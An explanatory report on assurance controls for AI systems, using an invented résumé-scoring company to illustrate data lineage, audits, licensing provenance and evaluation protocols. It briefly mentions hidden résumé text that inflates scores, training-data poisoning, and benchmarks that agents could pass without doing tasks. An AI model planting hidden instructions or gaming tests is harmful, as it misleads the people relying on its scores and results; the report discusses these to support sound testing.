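# Assurance controls for AI systems: data lineage, evaluation, bias testing, red-teaming, monitoring and incident response

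## What an assurance control is

An assurance control is a procedure or mechanism that prevents, detects or corrects a specified failure in a system and leaves a record that it ran. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) need these controls because they make claims about their systems, such as that a system is accurate enough for its job or treats men and women alike, and other people have reason to ask for evidence. Much of the vocabulary comes from accounting and computer security, where the practice is older.

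This report covers six assurance controls for AI systems. Data lineage is the record of where data came from, how it changed and which model versions it went into. Evaluation tests the system by a written protocol, and bias testing compares how the system treats different groups of people. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the system to make it fail. Monitoring tracks the system's behaviour in use. Incident response is what the organisation does when the system causes harm or breaks a stated limit.

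### The hiring example

The example for all six controls is an invented company that receives 2,000 job applications a month. The company bought a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write) from a vendor and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 60,000 of its own past hiring decisions. Those decisions come in five yearly batches of 12,000. The resulting system scores every application, and applications above a threshold go to a recruiter. Version 1 was trained on only the four older batches, while versions 2 and 3 were also trained on the newest one.

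A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer uses it in its own work. The vendor developed the original language model. The hiring company is the deployer, and because it fine-tuned the model and built the scoring around it, it is also the developer of the scoring system. The vendor can test the model it sold, but it has never seen the 60,000 decisions that shaped the scores.

The company is fictional, but its use of AI is ordinary. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) issued a draft security outline that includes "Candidate Recruitment Automation" as one of two business cases. In this case, a model scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first screening. The organisation updates the model after interviews and hires.

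### Test, rule and finding

Suppose an analyst at the company runs version 2 on past applications and compares the share of women who pass the threshold with the share of men. This is an evaluation, meaning a test of the system that yields a result.

Suppose also that a company rule requires the comparison before any new version goes live. The rule names the person who must do it, sets how large a gap blocks the release, and requires a signed report. The rule and its execution together are a control. Without the rule, the analyst might choose to test version 2 but not version 3.

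Some months later, a reviewer from another department audits the work, which means examining it against stated criteria and reporting findings. The reviewer compares the signed report with the rule, repeats part of the calculation, and finds that the analyst followed the procedure but left out every application that did not state the applicant's sex.

Assurance, the goal of all this work, is justified confidence that a claim about the system is true, based on evidence about both the system and the process that produced it. The analyst's result is evidence about the system, while the reviewer's finding is mostly evidence about the process. The finding also weakens the analyst's result, because nobody knows how the missing applicants fared.

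Not everyone defines these terms this way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which also tries out its own assurance method, separates audit from assurance. It defines an audit as an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to determine what is wrong with the system. Assurance covers the process as well as the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to improve the system together with the people responsible for it. An audit is then one large part of assurance. The paper borrows the distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a business's statements against the activities behind them, while assurance examines how the business produces its records.

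Other researchers use "audit" for both. Raji and colleagues, whom Kim and colleagues cite, treat an audit as an end-to-end evaluation across the life of a system, and the "ecosystem audits" of Birhane and colleagues cover the design and deployment processes. Security practitioners also mix the terms. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tells auditors to read policies and interview staff, which Kim and colleagues would class as assurance. The dispute is largely about labels. Under the definition above, an audit can examine process or outcomes at any point, as long as it starts from criteria and ends in findings. But a buyer can learn very little from the word "audit" on a report, and has to ask what the auditor examined and when.

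### From claim to judgement

A control is useful only if it supports a claim and leaves a record, and a person then judges whether the record bears the claim out. For example, the claim may be that version 2 does not pass women at a markedly lower rate than men. The control is the comparison of the two rates before release, and the record is a signed, dated report that gives the version, the applications in the test set and both rates.

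An assurance control can fail at any step. The claim "Our system is fair" is too vague for any test to support. A test that compares men and women cannot support a claim about how the system treats older applicants. If the report leaves out the version number, readers cannot tell whether the results apply to the system now in use. And a judge who reports to the head of the project has a motive to accept the evidence.

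Someone may also fill in a form for a test that never took place, so assessors do more than read records. NIST gives them three methods: examine, interview and test. At the hiring company, an assessor would examine the signed report, interview the analyst about how the test set was put together, and rerun the comparison to see whether it gives the same rates. A broad claim such as "this system is fit for screening applicants" needs many chains. One way to join them is an assurance case, which is a written argument that ties a claim to its evidence.

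### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A preventive control stops a failure from happening, a detective control finds a failure that has happened, and a corrective control limits the damage and fixes the cause.

The same procedure can be preventive or detective, depending on where it comes in the process. Comparing pass rates detects a fault in the model. If the company does this before release and holds back any version that fails, it also prevents harm to applicants, but if the company checks only last quarter's decisions, it detects harm to people the system has already turned away. In its draft outline, NIST treats quality metrics as a preventive control, in which an organisation sets its own metrics and models that miss them should not go into use. Its entry on system monitoring describes a detective control, in which automated tools track activity around the model and alert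 staff according to severity.

| Control | A failure it addresses in the hiring example | Main kind | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | A faulty batch of decisions enters training and nobody knows which versions contain it | Preventive if the company refuses undocumented data; otherwise an aid to detection and correction | Log linking batches to versions |
| Evaluation | Scores have little to do with suitability for the job | Preventive as a release gate, otherwise detective | Protocol and results |
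| Bias testing | One group passes the threshold far less often | Preventive as a release gate, otherwise detective | Rates by group, with the version tested |
| Red-teaming | Hidden text in a résumé raises its score | Detective, and preventive if repair comes before release | Log of attacks and outcomes |
| Monitoring | Scores shift after launch as the applicants change | Detective | Alerts and notes on their review |
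| Incident response | A faulty version goes on rejecting applicants | Corrective | Timeline, decisions and repairs |

Most of these controls find problems. Only incident response is mainly for correcting them, and it depends on the others. The company cannot withdraw every version trained on a bad batch of data unless its lineage log shows that versions 2 and 3 were trained on it. An alert also does not help an applicant until someone with the authority to pause the system reads it.

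### Design and operation

A control can be well designed but not carried out. Suppose the hiring company has a second rule that requires the analyst to repeat the comparison every quarter on live applications and pause the system if the gap exceeds the limit. The rule has a clear measure, a named owner and a consequence. In January the analyst moves to another job and nobody takes over the task. The policy is still on the intranet, and the system keeps scoring 6,000 applications a quarter, but no one repeats the comparison.

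An auditor who reads only the policy will miss a problem that asking for the last two quarterly reports would reveal. Auditors therefore examine design (would the control work if people carried it out?) separately from operation (do they carry it out?). For several governance controls, the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines have the auditor start with "policy examination" and end with "implementation validation". For exceptions to company policy, the auditor first verifies that a formal process exists for granting them and that it requires a rationale, an approver and an expiry or review date. The auditor then checks whether a sample of granted exceptions met those requirements.

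Conversely, staff sometimes do sensible work that nobody has written down. Under the guidelines, an auditor who finds no documented procedure for the ownership of personal data should interview the people responsible and observe what they do. Such a control operates, but it may lapse when the person who remembers it leaves.

A control can also operate as planned without achieving its purpose. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, its general process for managing security and privacy risk, has assessors determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. For example, the analyst might compare the average scores of men and women each quarter, as scheduled. The averages can be equal even when far fewer women pass, if men's scores are more spread out and the threshold is high. The check would then be completed on time and fully documented,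 but it would not detect the gap in pass rates it was meant to find.

### Where the lists of controls come from

Most organisations draw on published sources for their controls. Four sources come up repeatedly, and they differ in how closely they describe an actual procedure.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, is the most general. It is meant to help organisations manage AI risks to individuals, organisations and society. NIST is now revising version 1.0, so a company that cites the framework in its policies would do well to specify the version. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) page, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

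ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers the management system an organisation uses to govern its AI. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the standard sets requirements and high-level control objectives, and organisations can seek certification against it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much more detailed. Version 1.1, from 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with a questionnaire, implementation guidance and guidance for auditors. Bregkou, an analyst at the Alliance, compares other frameworks with it. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 objectives and does not cover 5 at all. NIST's framework, together with its companion document on generative AI, fully covers 18 and does not cover 110 at all. Bregkou says this is because NIST wrote a risk framework and never intended it to be a catalogue of controls. That seems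 right. The comparison also uses the Alliance's own list as the standard, so a low count does not measure a framework's quality.

The fourth source, NIST's set of control overlays for AI, is unfinished. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* page explains that an overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular technology or setting. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of developers. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST left earlier documents unaltered, so both names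 are in use. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) topic page still used the old name for the AI Risk Management Framework after a revision on 30 September.

NIST published no new text with the new name. In January it planned to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year and finish the series in 2027, resources permitting, but in October the January outline was still the latest document on the project page. The hiring company would probably need two of the overlays, since résumé screening falls under predictive AI and its language model under generative AI. Both together would still cover only part of its problem, because the overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and a system can be secure in all those respects and still treat applicants unfairly. The outline mentions bias mainly as a possible side effect of minor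 configuration changes, which could also introduce drift (a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy). NIST therefore wants organisations to analyse the impact of such changes.

### One control, from objective to auditor's check

The AI Controls Matrix covers bias in control GRC-11, "Bias and Fairness Assessment", in its governance, risk and compliance domain. The control's objective is for organisations to regularly evaluate AI systems, models, datasets and algorithms for bias and fairness, to ensure compliance with ethical standards.

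Who has to act on the control depends on their role. An application provider builds applications for end users on top of models, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026). An AI customer uses AI services and is responsible for controls within its own organisation. The hiring company is both, and the vendor is a model provider. As a customer, the company should obtain the vendor's audit report and look for gaps that matter to its own use, according to the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). The report is not enough, because the Alliance also has auditors confirm that a customer does not rely on its provider's audits alone.

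For GRC-11 the Cloud Security Alliance gives the customer's auditor five checks. Applied to the hiring company, they would run roughly as follows:

1. The auditor verifies that documented bias assessments exist and fit the company's fairness policy and the law. The company produces the policy and its signed reports on versions 1, 2 and 3.
2. Training and test data should reflect the kinds of diversity that the policy defines. The company shows who is in the 60,000 past decisions, and who is missing.
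3. Model development should include fairness constraints or other mitigation where the policy or an outside standard requires them. The company shows what it did during fine-tuning.
4. The auditor confirms that validated tools and metrics for finding and reducing bias are available and in use. A software licence would show only that they are available, so the company also needs output from actual runs.
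5. There should be a regular process for testing again, mitigating and reporting, ideally through model cards (short public or internal summaries of a model) or something equivalent. This is the check that would expose the abandoned quarterly comparison.

None of the five contains a number. They do not define how large a gap between groups is too large or how often "regularly" is, and several refer the auditor back to the company's own policy. When the Cloud Security Alliance put an earlier version of its *AICM Auditing Guidelines* (2025) out for review, it described them as a generic guide, neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. A catalogue for every industry could hardly be more specific. But where no law sets a limit, a company could write a policy that tolerates a wide gap, test against it every quarter, and pass the audit.

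## Data lineage: tracing what a system was built from

An auditor who wants to know whose applications are among the hiring company's 60,000 past decisions must first know which decisions were used to build each version of the system. With a lineage record, staff can trace a bad result back to the data behind it, or trace bad data forward to every result it may have affected.

### Provenance, lineage, documentation and attribution

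Provenance covers where data came from and the rights to use it. For the newest batch of hiring decisions, this includes which office made the decisions, when, and whether the company may lawfully reuse the applicants' files for training. Lineage is the path the data took afterwards. In this case, someone exported the batch from the personnel database, removed names and duplicates, and merged it with the four older batches. Dataset documentation describes the data for readers, for example in a two-page summary of what the batch contains and what it is suitable for. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples influenced a particular output, such as which past decisions lowered one applicant's score. The estimate can be wrong even if every record about the data is accurate.

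Usage varies. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* standard (2013) defines provenance broadly enough to include lineage, as does the Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025), which adds ownership, access and use. The narrower sense is useful because a company can have good lineage and bad provenance. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse, although the rights holders had given no such permission. A developer could have logged every step from the downloaded file to the finished model and still had no right to the books. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US federal court held that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and that the company settled for $1.5 billion.

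### How a company builds the record

The company first needs a fixed identifier for each file. A name like "decisions_latest" will not work, because someone will overwrite the file next year. A hash function provides an identifier by turning a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 always produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one label from "hired" to "rejected" gives a different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 string.

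The company hashes its five batches, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest digitally so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. A year later, an auditor can hash the stored batches again and compare. A match shows that a batch has not changed since the company made the manifest, but not that its labels were correct. Batch hashes also can't locate a single record, so staff need an identifier for each of the 60,000 decisions in case an applicant asks the company to delete their record.

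The second step is to connect the identifiers in a graph. PROV, the W3C model, has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a model. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. For example, the hiring data before and after cleaning are two entities, each with its own hash, and the cleaning is an activity that uses the first and produces the second.

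| Entity | Activity that produced it | What the activity used | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches 1 to 5 | Yearly exports | Personnel database | Personnel office |
| Training set A (48,000 decisions) | Cleaning and merging | Batches 1 to 4 | Analyst |
| Training set B (60,000 decisions) | Cleaning and merging | Batches 1 to 5 | Analyst |
| Version 1 | Fine-tuning | Training set A and the vendor's model | Engineer |
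| Version 2 | Fine-tuning | Training set B and the vendor's model | Engineer |
| Version 3 | Fine-tuning with new settings | Training set B and the vendor's model | Engineer |
| One applicant's score | Scoring | The application and one model version | Hiring company |

PROV also supports "provenance of provenance", a record of who made the provenance record and when. This matters to auditors because a graph that software built during the work is better evidence than one an engineer drew from memory shortly before the audit.

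The third step is to collect the information automatically. OpenLineage is an open standard for this. It distinguishes a job, such as the script that merges the batches, from a run, which is one execution of that job. According to OpenLineage's *Object Model*, each run has a unique identifier, and the pipeline typically sends one event when the run starts and another when it completes. Each event includes the time and can name the run's input and output datasets. A central program joins the events from many jobs into one graph. Optional attachments called facets hold further details, such as the exact version of the code.

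OpenLineage's *Dataset Type Facet* includes "MODEL" among the types of dataset, so version 2 can appear in the same graph as the batches that went into it. But OpenLineage derives a dataset's name from its location, so a file keeps its name when staff overwrite it. Another facet can record the dataset's version if the storage system keeps versions. If the hiring company stores its batches as ordinary files, it has to add the hashes itself. Work outside the pipeline is a bigger gap. When an analyst corrects 300 labels in a spreadsheet and uploads the result, no job runs and no event records the change. OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet* lets people enter such a link by hand, but somebody has to remember to.

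The last step links each model version to its outputs. Whenever the system scores an application, it should log the application's identifier, a hash of the text the model received, the model version, the score, the threshold and the time. Without this log, the company can find out what went into version 2 but not which applicants it scored.

### Backward from one rejected applicant

Suppose a rejected applicant complains. The log records that version 3 scored the application 58, against a threshold of 65. Staff follow the graph from version 3 to the fine-tuning run, then to training set B, the five batches and the office that exported them. Another branch ends at the vendor's model.

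Staff can already confirm that the company had approved version 3 and that the threshold was the right one. They can also compare the logged hash with the original application, which would reveal a fault such as a file converter dropping the second page of the résumé.

However, the trace does not explain the score. It leads to all 60,000 decisions, as it would for every other applicant version 3 scored, including those who passed. Even a perfect lineage record therefore cannot show which data influenced a particular result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint in the activity that produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from it. According to W3C, derivation requires some influence as well as use and generation, and PROV leaves it to others to establish that influence.

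Attribution tries to supply the missing part. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes it as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or reweighted. For an applicant *x* and one past decision *z*, removal gives:

influence of *z* on *x* = (score of *x* after training on all the data) − (score of *x* after training on all the data except *z*)

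If the applicant scores 58 now and would have scored 60 without decision *z*, the influence of *z* is −2. Measuring this directly for every decision would require retraining the model 60,000 times, so researchers approximate it. Many methods use gradients, which describe how each example pushes the model's parameters during training. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that avoids computing a gradient for every example by adjusting copies of the model in opposite directions and comparing how well they fit the training data.

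Researchers can check the estimates by retraining models on random subsets of the data and testing whether the attribution scores predict what those models produce. They can also use facts whose supporting documents are already known and test whether the method ranks those documents first.

The results are mixed. The bidirectional method agreed strongly with models that its developers retrained from scratch, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of reweighting or filtering the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that redundant data makes attribution less accurate, and the hiring example suggests one reason. If two nearly identical past decisions both count against the applicant, removing either one leaves the score at 58 because the other has the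 same effect, so each appears to have no influence. Removing both might raise the score to 62.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of attribution method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the type that supports a preferred claim. A company accused of training on biased decisions would have a motive to do this. For now, an attribution score is a reasonable lead for staff to follow up, but weak evidence for an audit finding.

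### Forward from the newest batch

Suppose the company discovers that its newest batch is mislabelled. It had changed its personnel software that year, and the new export marked everyone who withdrew an application as "rejected". The model was therefore learning to treat strong candidates who had taken jobs elsewhere as candidates the company had rejected.

Staff start from the hash of batch 5 and look for every activity that used it. They find the merge that produced training set B, and from there the two fine-tuning runs that produced versions 2 and 3. Version 1 does not appear, because it came from training set A. The output log then shows that versions 2 and 3 have scored 6,000 applications over three months.

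The search should cover test data as well as models. If the analyst took test cases from batch 5, the same wrong labels distorted the evaluation of versions 2 and 3, and possibly of version 1. (The log can also expose test items that leaked into the training data.)

The fault may not have changed the result for all 6,000 applicants exposed to it. Batch 5 makes up a fifth of the training set, only some of its labels are wrong, and many applicants would have got the same result anyway. To estimate the effect, the company could correct the labels, retrain, score the 6,000 applications again and see which results change. Scoring them with version 1 would be quicker, but the results would be harder to interpret because version 1 also lacks the correct labels in batch 5. Retraining also involves some randomness, so a few results near the threshold might change even with identical data. The company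 can measure this by retraining once on the uncorrected data. Incident response covers what the company owes the applicants in the meantime.

Without lineage, the company would have to treat every application it ever scored as suspect, or guess from dates. Missing records can also have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-app company that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures, to delete its algorithms. According to IAPP, a body for privacy professionals, the order was made partly because Everalbum could not show in which states it had obtained valid consent. Michael Meehan, general counsel of the software company Howso, told IAPP that provenance records could let a company identify the properly obtained data and avoid deleting everything. Howso belongs to the group that wrote the standard Meehan was recommending. He also overstates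 the benefit a little, since deleting records does not remove what a model has already learned from them. A company would still have to retrain, but it would know which data it could keep.

### What audits of public datasets have found

The hiring company made its own training data. Many developers instead combine datasets that others have collected, repackaged and passed on, and they rely on whatever records came with the data.

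In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked the licence records for 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. They gathered each dataset's licence information from hosting sites and papers, looked for a licence the creators had given the data itself, and sorted the results by permitted use. They then compared their findings with the entries on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers find code, models and datasets.

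The sites gave no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets. After the review, about 30 per cent still had none. The sites listed a licence that was too permissive in 29 per cent of cases on GitHub, 27 per cent on Hugging Face and 16 per cent on Papers with Code. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Their corrections rely on what the creators reported, and a creator who copied text from elsewhere may have had no right to license it.

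Those figures describe the sites in 2023. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) studied a much larger collection and followed licences further downstream. It covered 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models, and linked the most popular ones to nearly 140,000 software repositories.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced 124,278 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model to an application. They examined the datasets and models labelled with one of three common permissive licences, which allow wide reuse if people pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 96.5 per cent of these datasets and 95.8 per cent of these models. Even when datasets included both the text and the notice, only 27.6 per cent of the models trained on them kept the notice.

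*Don't Trust the Label*, from the same research group, traced licence terms through 232,270 chains of datasets, models and applications. In 62.3 per cent of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time, while every licence type with stronger obligations survived less than 7 per cent of the time. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled with a permissive licence and appears in 1,656 applications. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms.

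The later audits measure labels and files, and a missing label does not prove that a use is unlawful. *Don't Trust the Label* traces chains only for models whose publishers name their training datasets, which are 7.1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the rest may be better or worse. The audits show that records are poor, but they did not test whether companies with good records find faults sooner or harm fewer people. The case for lineage as a control rests mostly on reasoning like that in the example of the mislabelled batch.

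### Standards and legal duties

Standards bodies are trying to make such records uniform, so that buyers do not have to learn each supplier's format. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, began one of these efforts. According to IAPP, the 19 companies that took part studied 25 uses of data and reduced 53 candidate standards to eight. In March 2025, OASIS, which develops open technical standards, announced a committee to turn version 1.0.0 of the Alliance's standards into a formal standard (OASIS, 2025).

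Bobbit, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, lists the eight areas as source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. Source and lineage are separate entries, so a supplier cannot answer one by filling in the other. According to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026), the committee's first public draft is dated 7 May 2026 and was open for comment until 12 June. A standard like this would be most useful to the hiring company when it buys data or a model. The company's own log needs more detail, down to the individual run.

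NIST's draft AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides one template for datasets and one for models. It is voluntary and does not cover whole systems, because NIST considers documentation practice at that level less mature. The hiring company could use it to describe its 60,000 decisions and its fine-tuned model, but not the threshold or the software around the model. NIST invited comments until 16 September 2026 and intends to submit a later version for development as an international standard.

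The draft has fields for most of the information needed for a trace, including a signed manifest of hashes, the chain of custody as data passed between organisations and processes, and the earlier models from which a model was derived. All three are optional. The basic dataset template requires only enough information to identify the dataset, so a publisher could claim conformity without disclosing anything about where the data came from. NIST's more detailed default version requires some information on composition and provenance, but the chain of custody is still optional. A buyer who sees a claim of conformity should ask which version the supplier used.

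Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site. If the vendor in the hiring example sells its model in the EU, the company could read this summary to learn something about the model's training content, but couldn't use it to trace a score to a record.

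The other duty, in Article 10, concerns data governance for high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications. The article's 2024 text covers where data comes from and how people prepare it, including labelling and cleaning. A lineage log would be natural evidence for both. The duty does not yet apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes recruitment, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

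### Where the trace stops

Developers can trace lineage even for very large collections by archiving a web crawl, hashing every page and logging every filter, though this takes resources. Provenance is harder, because a web address does not show who wrote the text or whether the writer agreed to its use. NIST's draft makes allowance for this by advising publishers with too many sources to list to describe the kinds of source and how one would have come to be included. Such a description is enough for a reader to judge the collection in general, but not for a site owner to find out whether it includes a particular page.

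Large training datasets are also impractical to inspect by hand. In a poisoning attack, someone alters training data to change a model's behaviour. Research on these attacks implies that checking items one by one is not enough, because examples that look harmless individually can do damage together.

The origin of a synthetic example includes the model that wrote it and that model's own training data, which is often undisclosed. Mahari and colleagues found that 45.5 per cent of the datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use were synthetic, against 12.8 per cent of the commercially usable ones. Suppose the hiring company had used a second language model to shorten every résumé before training. If that model tended to leave out career breaks, the omission would affect all five batches, and no single faulty file would explain it. To find the cause, the company would need the original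 résumés, the prompt and the exact version of the second model. NIST's draft recommends that publishers describe how they generated synthetic data and what share of the dataset it makes up.

The hiring company cannot trace a bought model past its supplier, so the model appears in the company's lineage graph as a single entity with no recorded sources. If the company holds a copy of the model file, it can at least identify the model by the file's hash. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the company has to rely on a version name, which the vendor could leave unchanged when it changes the model. The contract should therefore require a fixed identifier and notice of any change. It could also require the vendor to report training data that later turns out to be faulty, because the company cannot discover this for itself.

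Data can influence an agent's results without being used in training. An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and uses tools, such as web search, to complete a task. If the hiring company let its system look up applicants' personal websites, a score could depend on a page that the applicant rewrote a week later. The training data records would not include that page. For every score, the system would have to log which pages it opened and which tool results it received, with the time and a hash of each. A hash cannot recover the original page, so the company would also need to keep a copy. It would then hold extra personal information about 2,000 people a month and have to decide who may see it and when to delete it. Once the copies are deleted, the company can no longer fully reconstruct the scores that depended on them.

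## Evaluation protocols: turning a requirement into a test

The hiring company can learn from its lineage log which past decisions went into version 3, but not whether the scores are good enough to use. To find that out, it has to test the system, and the result depends on many small choices, such as which applications to include and what counts as a right answer. An analyst who makes those choices after seeing the scores can often reach whatever result the project needs. An evaluation protocol guards against this by setting out the full procedure in advance: the items, prompts, settings, scoring, number of runs and the rule for reading the result.

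Two documents from 2026 describe how to write an evaluation protocol. NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program puts a fixed set of items to a model and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and does not seem to have issued a final version. Its list of announcements included none in early December, although the list has gaps.

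The other document is *Best Practice*, published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It still cites the NIST text as an initial draft. It is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests and does not cover how to build new ones. The hiring company has to build its own test because no public benchmark contains its applicants. In August, NIST published a draft for organisations in that position, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for deriving a custom test from an organisation's own objectives.

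### The decision and the construct

A protocol starts with the decision that the test will inform. The hiring company has to decide whether version 3 may screen applications without a recruiter reading those below the threshold. It would need a different test to choose between two vendors, or to find out whether the system saves time.

The decision also determines which errors matter most. In the Network's hiring example, a business that fears missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of good applicants that the system passes. One that wants to spare its recruiters from reviewing weak applicants should look at precision, the share of the applicants it passes who are good.

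The company next defines the construct, which is what the test is supposed to measure. It wants to measure suitability for the job, but nobody can observe that directly in a résumé. It therefore uses a stand-in, agreement with recruiters, which is the share of applications on which version 3 and a recruiter reach the same result. The Network asks evaluators to define the construct precisely and to state what it excludes. The definition here might cover English-language applications for office and warehouse jobs, and exclude internal promotions.

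A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. It has external validity if the result holds in real use. A test can have either without the other. For example, a model's agreement with recruiters might be as high in daily work as in the test and still be a poor measure of suitability.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a failure of construct validity in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should refuse them. The scoring counted an empty answer as a refusal, so a program that never answered passed 38 per cent of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

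Zhu and colleagues check agent benchmarks for two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring gives a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. On one benchmark, an agent could score 100 per cent without completing any task.

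The hiring company's measure has a similar weakness. If recruiters would interview 100 of 500 applicants, a program that rejects everyone matches their decisions 80 per cent of the time. The company should calculate this baseline before deciding what score would be impressive.

### Choosing the items

The test items must come from outside the 60,000 past decisions because version 3 was trained on all of them. Recent live decisions are also unsuitable. Once a scoring system is in use, recruiters see only the applications above the threshold, so there is no record of whether they would have interviewed any of the applicants below it. The company therefore takes one month's 2,000 applications and has recruiters judge every one without seeing a score.

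The Network recommends splitting such a collection into three sets with no items in common. The first, perhaps two to five items, is for trying things out by hand. The second is a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the collection, for comparing prompts and settings. The third, the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, is for the final test. The company puts 5 applications in the first set, 1,495 in the second and 500 in the third. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a company with a very large collection could use a smaller share for tuning.

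Separate files can overlap in content. Someone who applied both last year and this year may have sent nearly the same résumé each time. The two files have different hashes, so a search for exact copies would miss the overlap, and the analyst also has to compare names or text.

People also make mistakes in the answer key. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rose across the board when it used only the 26 sound tasks. At the hiring company, a second recruiter could independently judge 200 of the 500 test applications. Where the recruiters disagree, a manager can check whether one misread the file or the case is hard to judge.

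### Elicitation, prompts and settings

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. How far to take it depends on the decision. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm should look for the most the model can do, because with a clumsy prompt it would miss an ability that a determined user might find. The hiring company wants to know how version 3 will behave in ordinary use. It can try out prompts on the tuning set, but the final test has to use the prompt, settings and threshold it will deploy.

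The Network says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is tuning on the items used for the final score. Suppose the analyst tries 20 prompts on the same 500 applications and reports the best score. If all 20 were equally good, with a true agreement of 86 per cent, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 89 per cent by luck. In practice the prompts would tend to fail on the same applications, so the inflation would be smaller. Testing the winning prompt once on fresh items removes this inflation.

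The protocol also has to specify the system under test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the system's identity from its operational context. The identity includes the name, the version and whether the model is fine-tuned. The context includes how the evaluator accesses the model, the tools it has, its settings and its computing budget.

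The temperature setting controls how random the model's choice of words is, but outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because the provider processes requests in changing batches. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and more effort generally gives better results at a higher price. The same model can also perform differently at two providers. If one accepts only shorter texts, version 3 might never receive the last page of a long résumé.

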